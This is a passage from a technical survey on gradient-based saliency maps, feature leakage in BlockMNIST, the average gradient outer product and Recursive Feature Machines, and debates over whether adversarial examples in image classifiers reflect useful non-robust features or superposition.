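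ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. For one robust SVHN network trained against changes of 2/255, the top 5% of pixels gave about 40 points more accuracy than the bottom 5%. At k = 20%, three other standard convolutional architectures scored about −5, 1 and 2 points, and adversarial training at 6/255 raised the score to about 15. Stronger adversarial training increased the score on all four datasets.

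The standard ResNets may have failed because their largest gradients, like those of the standard Swin-B of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, are in flat regions instead of at edges. Keeping the top pixels would then discard most of the outlines. This explanation is more likely than the freedom to shift logits alone, because the ResNets' loss gradients also scored below zero for k under about 30%.

### What retraining can and cannot test

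DiffROAR measures how much information the remaining pixels contain, which may differ from how much the original network used them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network may learn different features, but cite evidence that networks of the same architecture tend to learn similar ones.

An example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) shows that a model can rely on an input that is uninformative by itself. The model receives x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is an unrelated disturbance. The correct output is x₁ − x₂, with gradient (1, −1), so the model needs both inputs equally. But a model retrained on x₂ alone could do no better than chance. DiffROAR would therefore count the large derivative for x₂ as an error, although the derivative correctly describes how the original model uses x₂.

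Redundancy causes the opposite problem, because if every pixel reveals the class on its own, the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels are equally useful and the score is zero whatever the map looks like. The pattern of missing pixels may also reveal the label, since it depends on the class the original network predicted.

Testing the original network without retraining does not solve the problem. When Shah and colleagues tried this, the standard ResNets still failed but the standard fully connected networks passed, possibly because the masked images differed from the training images to varying degrees. A more conclusive test needs images whose informative pixels are known in advance.

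### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Shah and colleagues built such a dataset, BlockMNIST, by stacking two 28 × 28 blocks in each image. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern of straight lines in every image, so it carries no information about the class. The digit is on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

Standard and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% test accuracy, and blacking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the logit gradients of the standard networks were large in both blocks, while those of the robust networks were large only on the digit. The standard networks also had a much greater share of their highest-ranked pixels in the uninformative block. The same pattern appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

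Shah and colleagues call this *feature leakage*, meaning that the gradient at one image highlights places where informative features occur in other images. They tested the explanation by always putting the digit in the top block. The gradients of standard networks trained on these images highlighted the digit and left the lower block almost blank.

The networks trained with the digit at the top had only about 55% accuracy when it appeared at the bottom, so they had learned to use absolute position. This may seem surprising, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere.

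The leaked gradient is a valid measure of sensitivity, because a network that detects digits in both places should respond if faint strokes of a digit appear in the uninformative block. But it does not show that the network used the lines already there. It marks where features can occur, so it is closer to a description of the whole dataset than of one prediction.

Leftover initial weights do not seem to be the cause. On the four real datasets, the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than the gradients before training, and the two were uncorrelated.

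### Why standard training leaks

A simplified version of BlockMNIST shows why training produces a network that leaks rather than one that doesn't. Each input has ten values. One of the first five is 1 or −1, and its sign is the label. The other nine are zero. Two networks with one hidden layer can classify these inputs perfectly.

The summing network uses two hidden units. Both look only at the sum S of the first five values, and the score is proportional to

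ReLU(1 + S) − ReLU(1 − S)

The specialist network has a separate pair of units for each of the five positions. The pair for position i contributes an amount proportional to

ReLU(3x_i − 1) − ReLU(−3x_i − 1)

which is zero unless x_i is large. At any training input, the gradient of the summing network is equally large at all five positions, while that of the specialist network is non-zero only at the position that holds the signal.

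Standard training favours the summing network because it uses its weights more efficiently. Suppose the score is an average over hidden units, and each unit's weights and bias have a total length of 1. The summing network then gives every input a score of 0.20 in favour of the correct class, while the specialist network gives only 0.03, because most of its units are off at any one input. Shah and colleagues prove that the summing network has the largest possible margin (the smallest score across all inputs), and extend the result to larger blocks with a little noise. They combine this with an earlier theorem that infinitely wide networks reach a solution with the largest margin if gradient descent converges. In their experiments, networks with 10,000 hidden units also spread their gradients evenly over the five positions.

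The summing network is less robust than the specialist network. An L-infinity attack can lower all five values at once, so a change of 0.2 to each reduces a sum of 1 to zero. The specialist network withstands changes of up to 0.4, because its other units stay off until the changes exceed a third. Adversarial training at 0.35 therefore rules out the summing network, and networks that Shah and colleagues trained this way did highlight only the signal. They conjecture that adversarial training leads to the specialist network but have no proof. The two classifiers for the clustered data of Frei and colleagues differ in much the same way.

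### Sanity checks

Many other methods modify the input gradient to make clearer maps. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two tests that any map should pass if it is to explain a particular network:

- Replace the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. The map should change.
- Train the same architecture on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

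Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map by weighting the channels of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

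After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several groups of layers, a map of the gradient multiplied by the input still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of its entries were no longer related to those in the original map. The outline came from the image itself, so visual inspection is a poor way to judge such maps.

These tests can only rule methods out. For example, a standard network's gradient on BlockMNIST depends on the trained weights but still highlights the wrong block. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that even a failure may depend on the task. If an image contains one centred object, a random network may highlight that object too, so its map resembles the correct one. Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks designed to avoid this problem.

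The result on one of these tasks seems to conflict with the BlockMNIST result. Yona and Greenfeld joined two small photographs in random order, only one of which determined the label, and fine-tuned a standard ResNet-18 to about 77% accuracy. In their example maps, the plain gradient highlighted only the relevant photograph. They did not measure this across the dataset, so it is unclear how common leakage is outside simple images.

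### Planted features and vision transformers

More recent tests plant a feature in real photographs. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using three training sets. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a faint watermark. In the second, half of each had it, and in the third, none had it. Networks trained on the first set clearly relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that they score a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

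The maps did not reflect this difference. Whether a test image contained the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps assigned to the watermark's area, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without it. Clark and colleagues tested five attribution methods but not the plain gradient. Two of the five multiply gradients by input values, which can make bright shapes stand out whatever the network has learned.

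*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a test that includes the plain gradient. A network was trained on images in which a marker in a fixed place identified one class. The gradient map peaked at the marker in 96% of marked test images, and at the same place in 56% of unmarked ones. For Grad-CAM, the figures were 100% and 92%. Sensitivity to an absent feature is useful here because it can reveal the shortcut in an image that doesn't contain the marker. It may not be leakage, since the marker's absence is evidence for the other class. In BlockMNIST, by contrast, the absence of a digit from one block gives no information about the label.

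Fewer studies cover vision transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines of the objects. They measured the share of each map's total attribution that fell inside the outline. A random map would score 0.18.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
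|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| MobileViT (mixed) | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The plain gradients of the two pure transformers are much less concentrated on the object than those of the ResNet. The networks also differ in size, so Nishankar and colleagues do not attribute the exact differences to architecture. An object's outline only approximates the region a network uses. As *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out, a classifier that relies on the background will get a low score even if its map is accurate. The transformers may have less faithful gradients, or they may rely more on the background.

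## Gradients averaged over a dataset and the learning of features

Because of feature leakage, the gradient at a single BlockMNIST image partly reflects what occurs in other images. The average gradient outer product combines the gradients at all n inputs of a dataset explicitly:

G = (1/n) · Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)

Here J(x) is the input-output Jacobian. For a unit vector v, v·Gv is the mean squared slope of the outputs along v, summed over the outputs. The leading eigenvector of G, the one with the largest eigenvalue, is therefore the direction in which small input changes have the largest mean squared effect on the outputs.

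The function f(x) = (x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃)² has three inputs but varies only along the direction (1, 2, 2). Its gradient is 2(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃) times (1, 2, 2). At the data points (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), the gradients are (2, 4, 4) and (−2, −4, −4), so their plain average is zero. But both gradients have the same outer product, so the average outer product G is the matrix with rows (4, 8, 8), (8, 16, 16) and (8, 16, 16). Multiplying G by (1, 2, 2) gives 36 times that vector, and multiplying it by any perpendicular vector gives zero. The leading eigenvector of G therefore recovers the direction exactly, although both data points lie on the first axis. This works only because the function is known, since a model trained on these two points would learn nothing about how f depends on the other two inputs.

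### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that trained networks contain this average in their weights. A layer with weight matrix W stretches a direction v to the length ‖Wv‖, whose square is v·WᵀWv. The Gram matrix WᵀW therefore records how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of its input. The *neural feature ansatz* (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution) is

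WᵀW ∝ G^α

where G is computed with respect to the layer's input. Raising G to the power α keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. The original version has α = 1, while later work often uses 1/2. Either way, the layer should amplify most the directions that affect the output most.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks. They subtracted the initial weights from the trained ones before computing WᵀW, and the median correlation between its entries and those of G was above 0.85. For networks trained on four tasks with photographs of faces, the first-layer correlations ranged from 0.970 to 0.998.

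A convolutional layer applies the same filters to every patch of an image, so Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged the outer product of the gradients over patches in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023). The correlation between this average and the covariance of the layer's filters was above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13, both trained on ImageNet. The *Science* version of the original study, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (2024), extends the evidence to recurrent networks and transformer language models.

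### How much of the correlation is automatic

Some correlation is unavoidable, because W appears on both sides. By the chain rule,

G = WᵀKW

where K is the average gradient outer product with respect to Wx, the layer's output before the activation function. If K is the identity matrix, the ansatz with α = 1 holds for any weights, including random ones.

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, measured how much K contributes. They trained a network to fit a sum of products of pairs of inputs that depended on only five of the inputs. The similarity between WᵀW and G was 0.93. When they replaced K's eigenvectors with random ones but kept its eigenvalues, the similarity fell to 0.53. Training therefore aligns K with the weights, but a similarity of 0.9 is less impressive given that random eigenvectors produce 0.53.

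Gradient descent produces this alignment in a simple case that Radhakrishnan and colleagues analyse. Suppose the first layer starts at zero and there is only one training input x. Every update to W is then a column vector times xᵀ, so W always has the form b xᵀ, and WᵀW is a multiple of x xᵀ. The input gradient is Wᵀ times another vector, so it is parallel to x, as in normal alignment. G is therefore also a multiple of x xᵀ, and the ansatz holds exactly. With several inputs, this argument covers only the first step. The other proofs by Radhakrishnan and colleagues require linear networks, or infinitely wide later layers with random weights.

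### Recursive Feature Machines

The average can be computed for any differentiable model, so Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether it could teach features to a model that normally learns none. They chose kernel machines, which predict the output for x from its similarity to each training input:

f(x) = Σ α_i · exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖_M), with ‖v‖_M² = v·Mv

Ordinarily M is the identity, so every input value counts equally. A *Recursive Feature Machine*, or RFM, learns M as follows:

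1. Start with M equal to the identity.
2. Find the coefficients α_i that fit the training labels, by solving a system of linear equations.
3. Compute the average gradient outer product of the fitted function over the training inputs.
4. Use this matrix, or a power of it, as the new M, and return to step 2.

If M were the matrix G of the three-input example, two inputs that differed by (2, −1, 0) would be at distance zero instead of √5. The kernel machine would give them the same output, so it would only need to learn a function of one variable. In practice the first fit is imperfect, so M approaches such a matrix gradually.

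On the same 121 tabular tasks, the average accuracies were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% |
| Same kernel with M fixed | 83.76% |
| Random forest | 81.96% |
| Neural network | 79.37% |

The RFMs took 40 minutes and the neural networks took five hours on the same server. In 12 classification tasks with photographs of faces, the leading eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with the leading eigenvector of WᵀW, where W is the first-layer weight matrix of a trained network.

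These results support a causal role for the average. Correlations inside networks cannot, because WᵀW and G could resemble each other as by-products of training. An RFM has no weights trained by backpropagation and learns which inputs matter only through M, so its gain of 1.6 points over the fixed kernel must come from the reweighting. Most of its advantage over the neural network, however, comes from the kernel itself.

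The experiment does not establish that networks learn features in the same way, or that this particular matrix is necessary. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived an alternative from the fact that the weight gradient is zero once training has converged. With weight decay of strength λ, this implies for the first layer

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) · Σ ∇ₓloss(x_i) x_iᵀ

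This relation is exact and has no exponent to choose. In networks trained to convergence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it generally matched WᵀW better than G did. An RFM that used a symmetrised version of this matrix averaged 85.22% on the tabular tasks, against 85.10% with G and 83.71% with a fixed kernel. But the relation requires weight decay and matched the weights poorly for most of training, so it is of little use for explaining how features develop.

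Later papers extend RFMs. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) shows that the linear version generalises an established method for finding sparse solutions. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a deep version that follows each reweighting with an untrained random layer. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product as "concept vectors" in language models. For these models, an RFM should do better than a linear probe when a concept depends on several directions, or nonlinearly on one. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies the algorithm to close a gap with neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

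### Modular arithmetic in a kernel model

Grokking in neural networks involves gradient descent, a falling training loss and changing features together. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) separated these factors by training RFMs on arithmetic modulo 61. Each input has 122 values, two of which are set to 1 to mark the two numbers. The kernel machine fits every training label exactly at each iteration, so the training loss is always zero.

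For about the first eight iterations, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly changed. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. Since only M carries over between iterations, the learned features must account for the delayed generalisation.

M had been changing steadily from the start. Its blocks that link the first number to the second became *circulant*, meaning that each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place and wrapped round at the edge, or became mirror images of this pattern. An entry in a circulant block depends only on the difference of the two numbers modulo 61, and an entry in a mirrored block only on their sum, which is the structure of the task. For multiplication and division, the pattern appeared once Mallinar and colleagues reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

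They then imposed the pattern directly by transforming the inputs with a *random* block-circulant matrix. A standard kernel machine given these inputs did better than an RFM that had to learn such a matrix. Neural networks trained on 17.5% of all pairs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs on the transformed inputs, but not within 3,000 epochs on the original ones. So circulant structure is enough to solve the task, and the average is one way to find it.

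Ordinary networks with one hidden layer learned similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 between WᵀW and the square root of G. Penalising the sum of G's diagonal entries, the same quantity that GrokAlign penalises, also led to grokking where training without regularisation failed.

### The aligned variant

Walker and colleagues combined RFMs with normal alignment. For a normal-aligned model, G is a weighted sum of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ. They prove that if M has this form at one iteration, it also has it at the next. Their Recursive Feature Alignment Machine (RFAM) therefore initialises M to the covariance matrix of the data, which has a similar form, rather than to the identity.

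They attacked both models with PGD on the 121-task tabular benchmark and measured how many correctly classified test inputs the attack could change.

| Model | Test accuracy | Attack success | Normal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 84.9% | 71.6% | 0.31 |
| RFAM | 83.2% | 68.3% | 0.38 |

The differences are statistically significant but small. Multiplying accuracy by the share of attacks that failed gives a robust accuracy of roughly 24% for the RFM and 26% for the RFAM, so the RFAM gains about two points under attack and loses 1.7 points on clean data. Both models remain fragile, and a stronger attack might remove the difference. The change in alignment was also small, so the experiment is a weak test of whether alignment causes robustness. Changing the starting matrix may also have had effects besides the change in alignment.

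On a second benchmark, Walker and colleagues chose a mixture of the two starting matrices for each of 51 datasets. The plain RFM was best on 34. On the other 17, validation error improved by 5.27% on average. Because they used validation results to choose the mixture, the gain on new data may be smaller.

### Exceptions to the ansatz

For linear networks, theory explains both why the ansatz holds and why the exponent varies. Layers are *balanced* if W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. In a balanced two-layer linear network,

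G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

so W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of G. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to L layers, where the exponent is 1/L. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves balance, and weight decay creates it if the initial weights are unbalanced.

They also give the example of a ReLU network that computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) with one hidden unit per input, so WᵀW is the identity. If the data are spread evenly over the four quadrants, G is a quarter of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and no positive power of G is proportional to the identity. Yet the Pearson correlation between the entries of G and WᵀW is 1, because adding a constant to every entry does not change the correlation. The high correlations measured in real networks therefore do not rule out clear departures from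 proportionality.

Adding a third hidden unit with input weights (1, 1) and output weight zero makes the ansatz hold exactly without changing the function the network computes. So whether the ansatz holds does not depend only on that function.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed an example in which G and WᵀW differ more. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input the function varies only with x₁ and x₂, so these dominate G. But the network needs much larger weights for x₃ and x₄ to fit the rare inputs. After training, the similarity between G and WᵀW was below 0.068, while the relation derived from convergence reached 0.994. The example shows how an average can miss a feature that matters only on a few inputs, though real datasets are rarely so lopsided.

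### From influential directions to useful features

Averaging can also hide differences that are visible in a single gradient. In the simplified version of BlockMNIST, the gradient at one input distinguishes the summing network from the specialist network. But if the signal is equally common at each of the five positions, the diagonal of G is flat across those positions for both networks. They can then be told apart only by the off-diagonal entries, which are as large as the diagonal ones for the summing network and zero for the specialist.

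Adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but it can also change the average. In the two-pixel model, the leading eigenvector of G is about (0.53, 0.85), which is 69 degrees from (0.6, −0.8), the only direction that affects the label. Subtracting the mean logit from each logit before computing G corrects this, as it does for geometric complexity.

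Even for a single output, the target can vary steeply in a direction that matters little for accuracy. Tansley and colleagues use the target cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂. With n = 100 and x₁ spread evenly between −π and π, the first diagonal entry of the target's G is about 5,000 and the second is 1. The model f(x) = x₂ ignores x₁, but its error never exceeds 0.01. A model can therefore fit well without matching the target's G. It can also match G and fit badly, because adding a large constant to a perfect model ruins its predictions without changing G.

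The average is more reliable as a guide to what a model uses. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, and it reached 90.79% test accuracy. The diagonal of G was largest around the eyes. Giving every test face the same person's lips lowered accuracy by 3.66 points, while replacing the eye region marked by G lowered it by 27.22 points. One map can describe this whole dataset, probably because the faces are in nearly the same position in every photograph.

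An RFM amplifies whatever its current fit depends on, including shortcuts. In another experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues took photographs of aeroplanes and lorries and added a small star in the corner whose colour indicated the class. As M concentrated on the star, the RFM's test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100%. This feature worked because the test images also contained the star, and it would be useless on ordinary photographs.

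## Whether adversarial directions are useful features

The coloured star was a visible pattern that predicted the label. A standard network's loss gradient usually looks like noise, so it is unclear whether it also points to patterns that predict the label or only to quirks of the function the network learned.

The gradient alone does not show whether a steep direction is a useful feature. In the two-weight classifier with gradient (1, 10), the second input was always zero, and its weight of 10 was left over from the random initialisation. Suppose instead that the first input equals the label, 1 or −1, plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the second equals 0.1 times the label plus normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. Each input alone predicts the label correctly 84% of the time. The best classifier uses both, is right 92% of the time and has a gradient proportional to (1,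 10). The second input is then as informative as the first, although shifting it by only 0.2 makes its values for one class look like those for the other.

### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is *robust* if the average is still positive after an attacker changes each x, within the attack limit, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust. In the example above, the average is 0.71 for both inputs before the attack. An attack of 0.2 lowers it to 0.57 for the first and −0.71 for the second.

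These definitions do not distinguish patterns in the data from arbitrary properties of the function. The scores cos(πx) and cos(101πx) have the same values at both data points, so they are equally useful, but only the first is robust to a change of 8/255. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considers the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. The evidence for non-robust features in real images therefore has to come from experiments.

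### Training on mislabelled images

The main experiment of Ilyas and colleagues has five steps:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another.
3. Attack the image until the network assigns it to the target class. On CIFAR-10, the change has an L2 size of at most 0.5.
4. Label the changed image with the target class. To a person, it looks like the original image with the wrong label.
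5. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random targets make the visible content useless for predicting the new label. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned only from the visible content would misclassify almost every test image. The small perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

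Some of these patterns may be faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019) estimates in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces can explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy with random targets. The traces are a less likely explanation under the fixed rule, because the much stronger robust features of the original image then point to the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They started from unrelated images and changed each one until its last-layer features in an adversarially trained network matched those of a training image. A network trained in the ordinary way on these new images had good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they used a standard network's features instead, the newly trained network had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. Training data can thus make a network robust without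 adversarial training, although this data was itself made using an adversarially trained network.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports such features outside ordinary photographs. These features are useful only on average over a dataset, and *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which they mislead standard models and robust models do better.

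### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with a different attack, which lowers both the attacked network's loss for the target class and the average loss of ten other networks for the true class. The resulting image fools the attacked network, but the others still classify it correctly. The fixed rule gave each CIFAR-10 class the label of the next, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 on the perturbation.

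| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the relabelled images: accuracy on correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network: accuracy on labels shifted by one class | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The network trained on Nakkiran's images learned almost entirely from the visible content, so these perturbations contained practically no useful features. Even with PGD, the visible content had more influence than the perturbations. With L2 attacks of size 2.5, the perturbations had more influence, and accuracy was 33.2% on the correct labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones.

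Nakkiran also trained a ResNet-18 to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier for this task can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. The network was robust after one epoch, but once it had fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 training labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The fragility came from fitting wrong labels rather than from a fragile pattern in the data.

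The two studies establish that some adversarial examples come from useful features and others do not, and that both kinds often exist close to the same image. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing the other kind would leave the useful-feature kind in place. They added that the examples from which a new network learned nothing were the ones that did not transfer. In their own experiments, the architectures that learned most from the relabelled images were also the easiest to fool with transferred attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the relabelling result and uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots of a particular set of weights. An ordinary loss gradient probably mixes both kinds of direction, and neither experiment measures how much of a network's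 fragility each kind causes.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

If useful features can be fragile, a robust network may have to give up some accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues prove this for an artificial dataset in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The first input equals the label y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d further inputs equals ηy plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

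With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak input predicts the label correctly 51.2% of the time. The average of all the weak inputs has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An L-infinity attack of 0.06 moves the mean to −0.03y and cuts this accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

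The most accurate classifier on clean data has a gradient of about 2.9 for the first input and 0.06 for each weak input. The weak entries are individually small but sum to 600, so the attack lowers the score by 36, more than the typical score of 21. Each of these small entries corresponds to an input that predicts the label.

No other classifier can avoid the conflict. The theorem states that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy under attacks of size 2η or more is at most

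δ · p / (1 − p)

For a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, this limits accuracy under attack to 19%. The attack makes an input whose first value is correct look like a natural input from the other class whose first value is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of the natural data, so a classifier with a 1% error rate can misclassify at most a fifth of them. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the attacked inputs whose first value is correct. Those are 95% of the total, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

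The result depends on p being less than 1. If p were 1, the first input alone would give perfect accuracy, with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge implicitly assuming that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. Under that assumption, even unlimited data would not produce one.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real images do not satisfy this assumption. They measured the smallest L-infinity distance between training images of different classes. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. After they removed a few duplicates and noisy images, it was 3 times the limit on SVHN and 36 times the limit on a subset of ImageNet.

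If all possible natural images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. A natural image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change smaller than r alters each of these distances by less than r, so the nearest class stays the same.

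Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not all possible images, but argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets. The absence of close pairs in a sample is weak evidence of this in high dimensions. In the artificial dataset above, the closest pair from opposite classes in a sample of 50,000 would typically be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the attack limit. The sample would look well separated even though the classes overlap and the conflict is provable.

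Human vision, which *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) cites, is a better reason to think that robust and accurate classifiers exist. But the same paper proves that, for any dataset size, there are tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet no method can learn one that is both accurate and robust from that much data.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues also suggest that robust networks lose accuracy partly because they generalise poorly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy on training images and 83.5% on test images. Its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 93.5% on training images and 43.5% on test images. Adding dropout to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's predictions, raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering clean accuracy.

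### Features that share dimensions

Another explanation is that adversarial vulnerability comes from how the network represents features internally. Many researchers think networks represent each feature as a direction in a layer's activations. *Superposition* means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising all the others by 0.05 raises the first feature's reading by 0.5.

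Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition. However, vulnerability fell at one point where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as how many there are.

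*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) used a task in which the class with the largest total evidence is correct, which makes it possible to check whether an attack changed the true class. Its two-layer linear networks had adversarial examples when there were fewer hidden units than classes, but 1,000 attempts produced none when there was one unit per class. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the arrangement of features varied freely, and 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

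They also report cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 between PGD attacks and the attack direction that their theory predicts. This is limited evidence for the theory, because PGD would roughly follow that direction with or without superposition. The direction is the gradient of the difference between two logits, which is constant in a linear network. Removing the compression is a much better test, and it shows that superposition can be enough to cause vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary.

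The causal evidence from image networks is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and compared each attack's effect on the other classes' logits with the overlap between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. This shows that overlap influences the attack, but not that it makes the network fragile. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the analysis covers only the output layer and does not recover features from earlier layers.

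Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in image networks, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a long list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of robust ResNet-18s more accurately than those of non-robust ones, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD images activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images. Both results fit the account, but neither shows that reducing superposition would make a network robust.

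In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found evidence against the simplest version. They measured how evenly activity is spread over an autoencoder's features and used this to calculate an effective number of features per neuron. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was hard or the network small, but sometimes increased it when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, even as robustness improved.

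### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli propose a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a class's *perceptual manifold* as all the inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and raise the class's probability by gradient ascent until it passes 0.9. They measure dimension by the *participation ratio*,

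(Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If all the variance lies along one direction, the ratio is 1, and if it is equal along all of them, the ratio is their number.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For natural images of one class, it was about 10, and a nearest-neighbour method gave about 20. Across 18 networks, lower dimension was associated with higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks had ratios of about 250. Samples were recognisable only in the most robust networks, and only for a few classes with the lowest dimensions.

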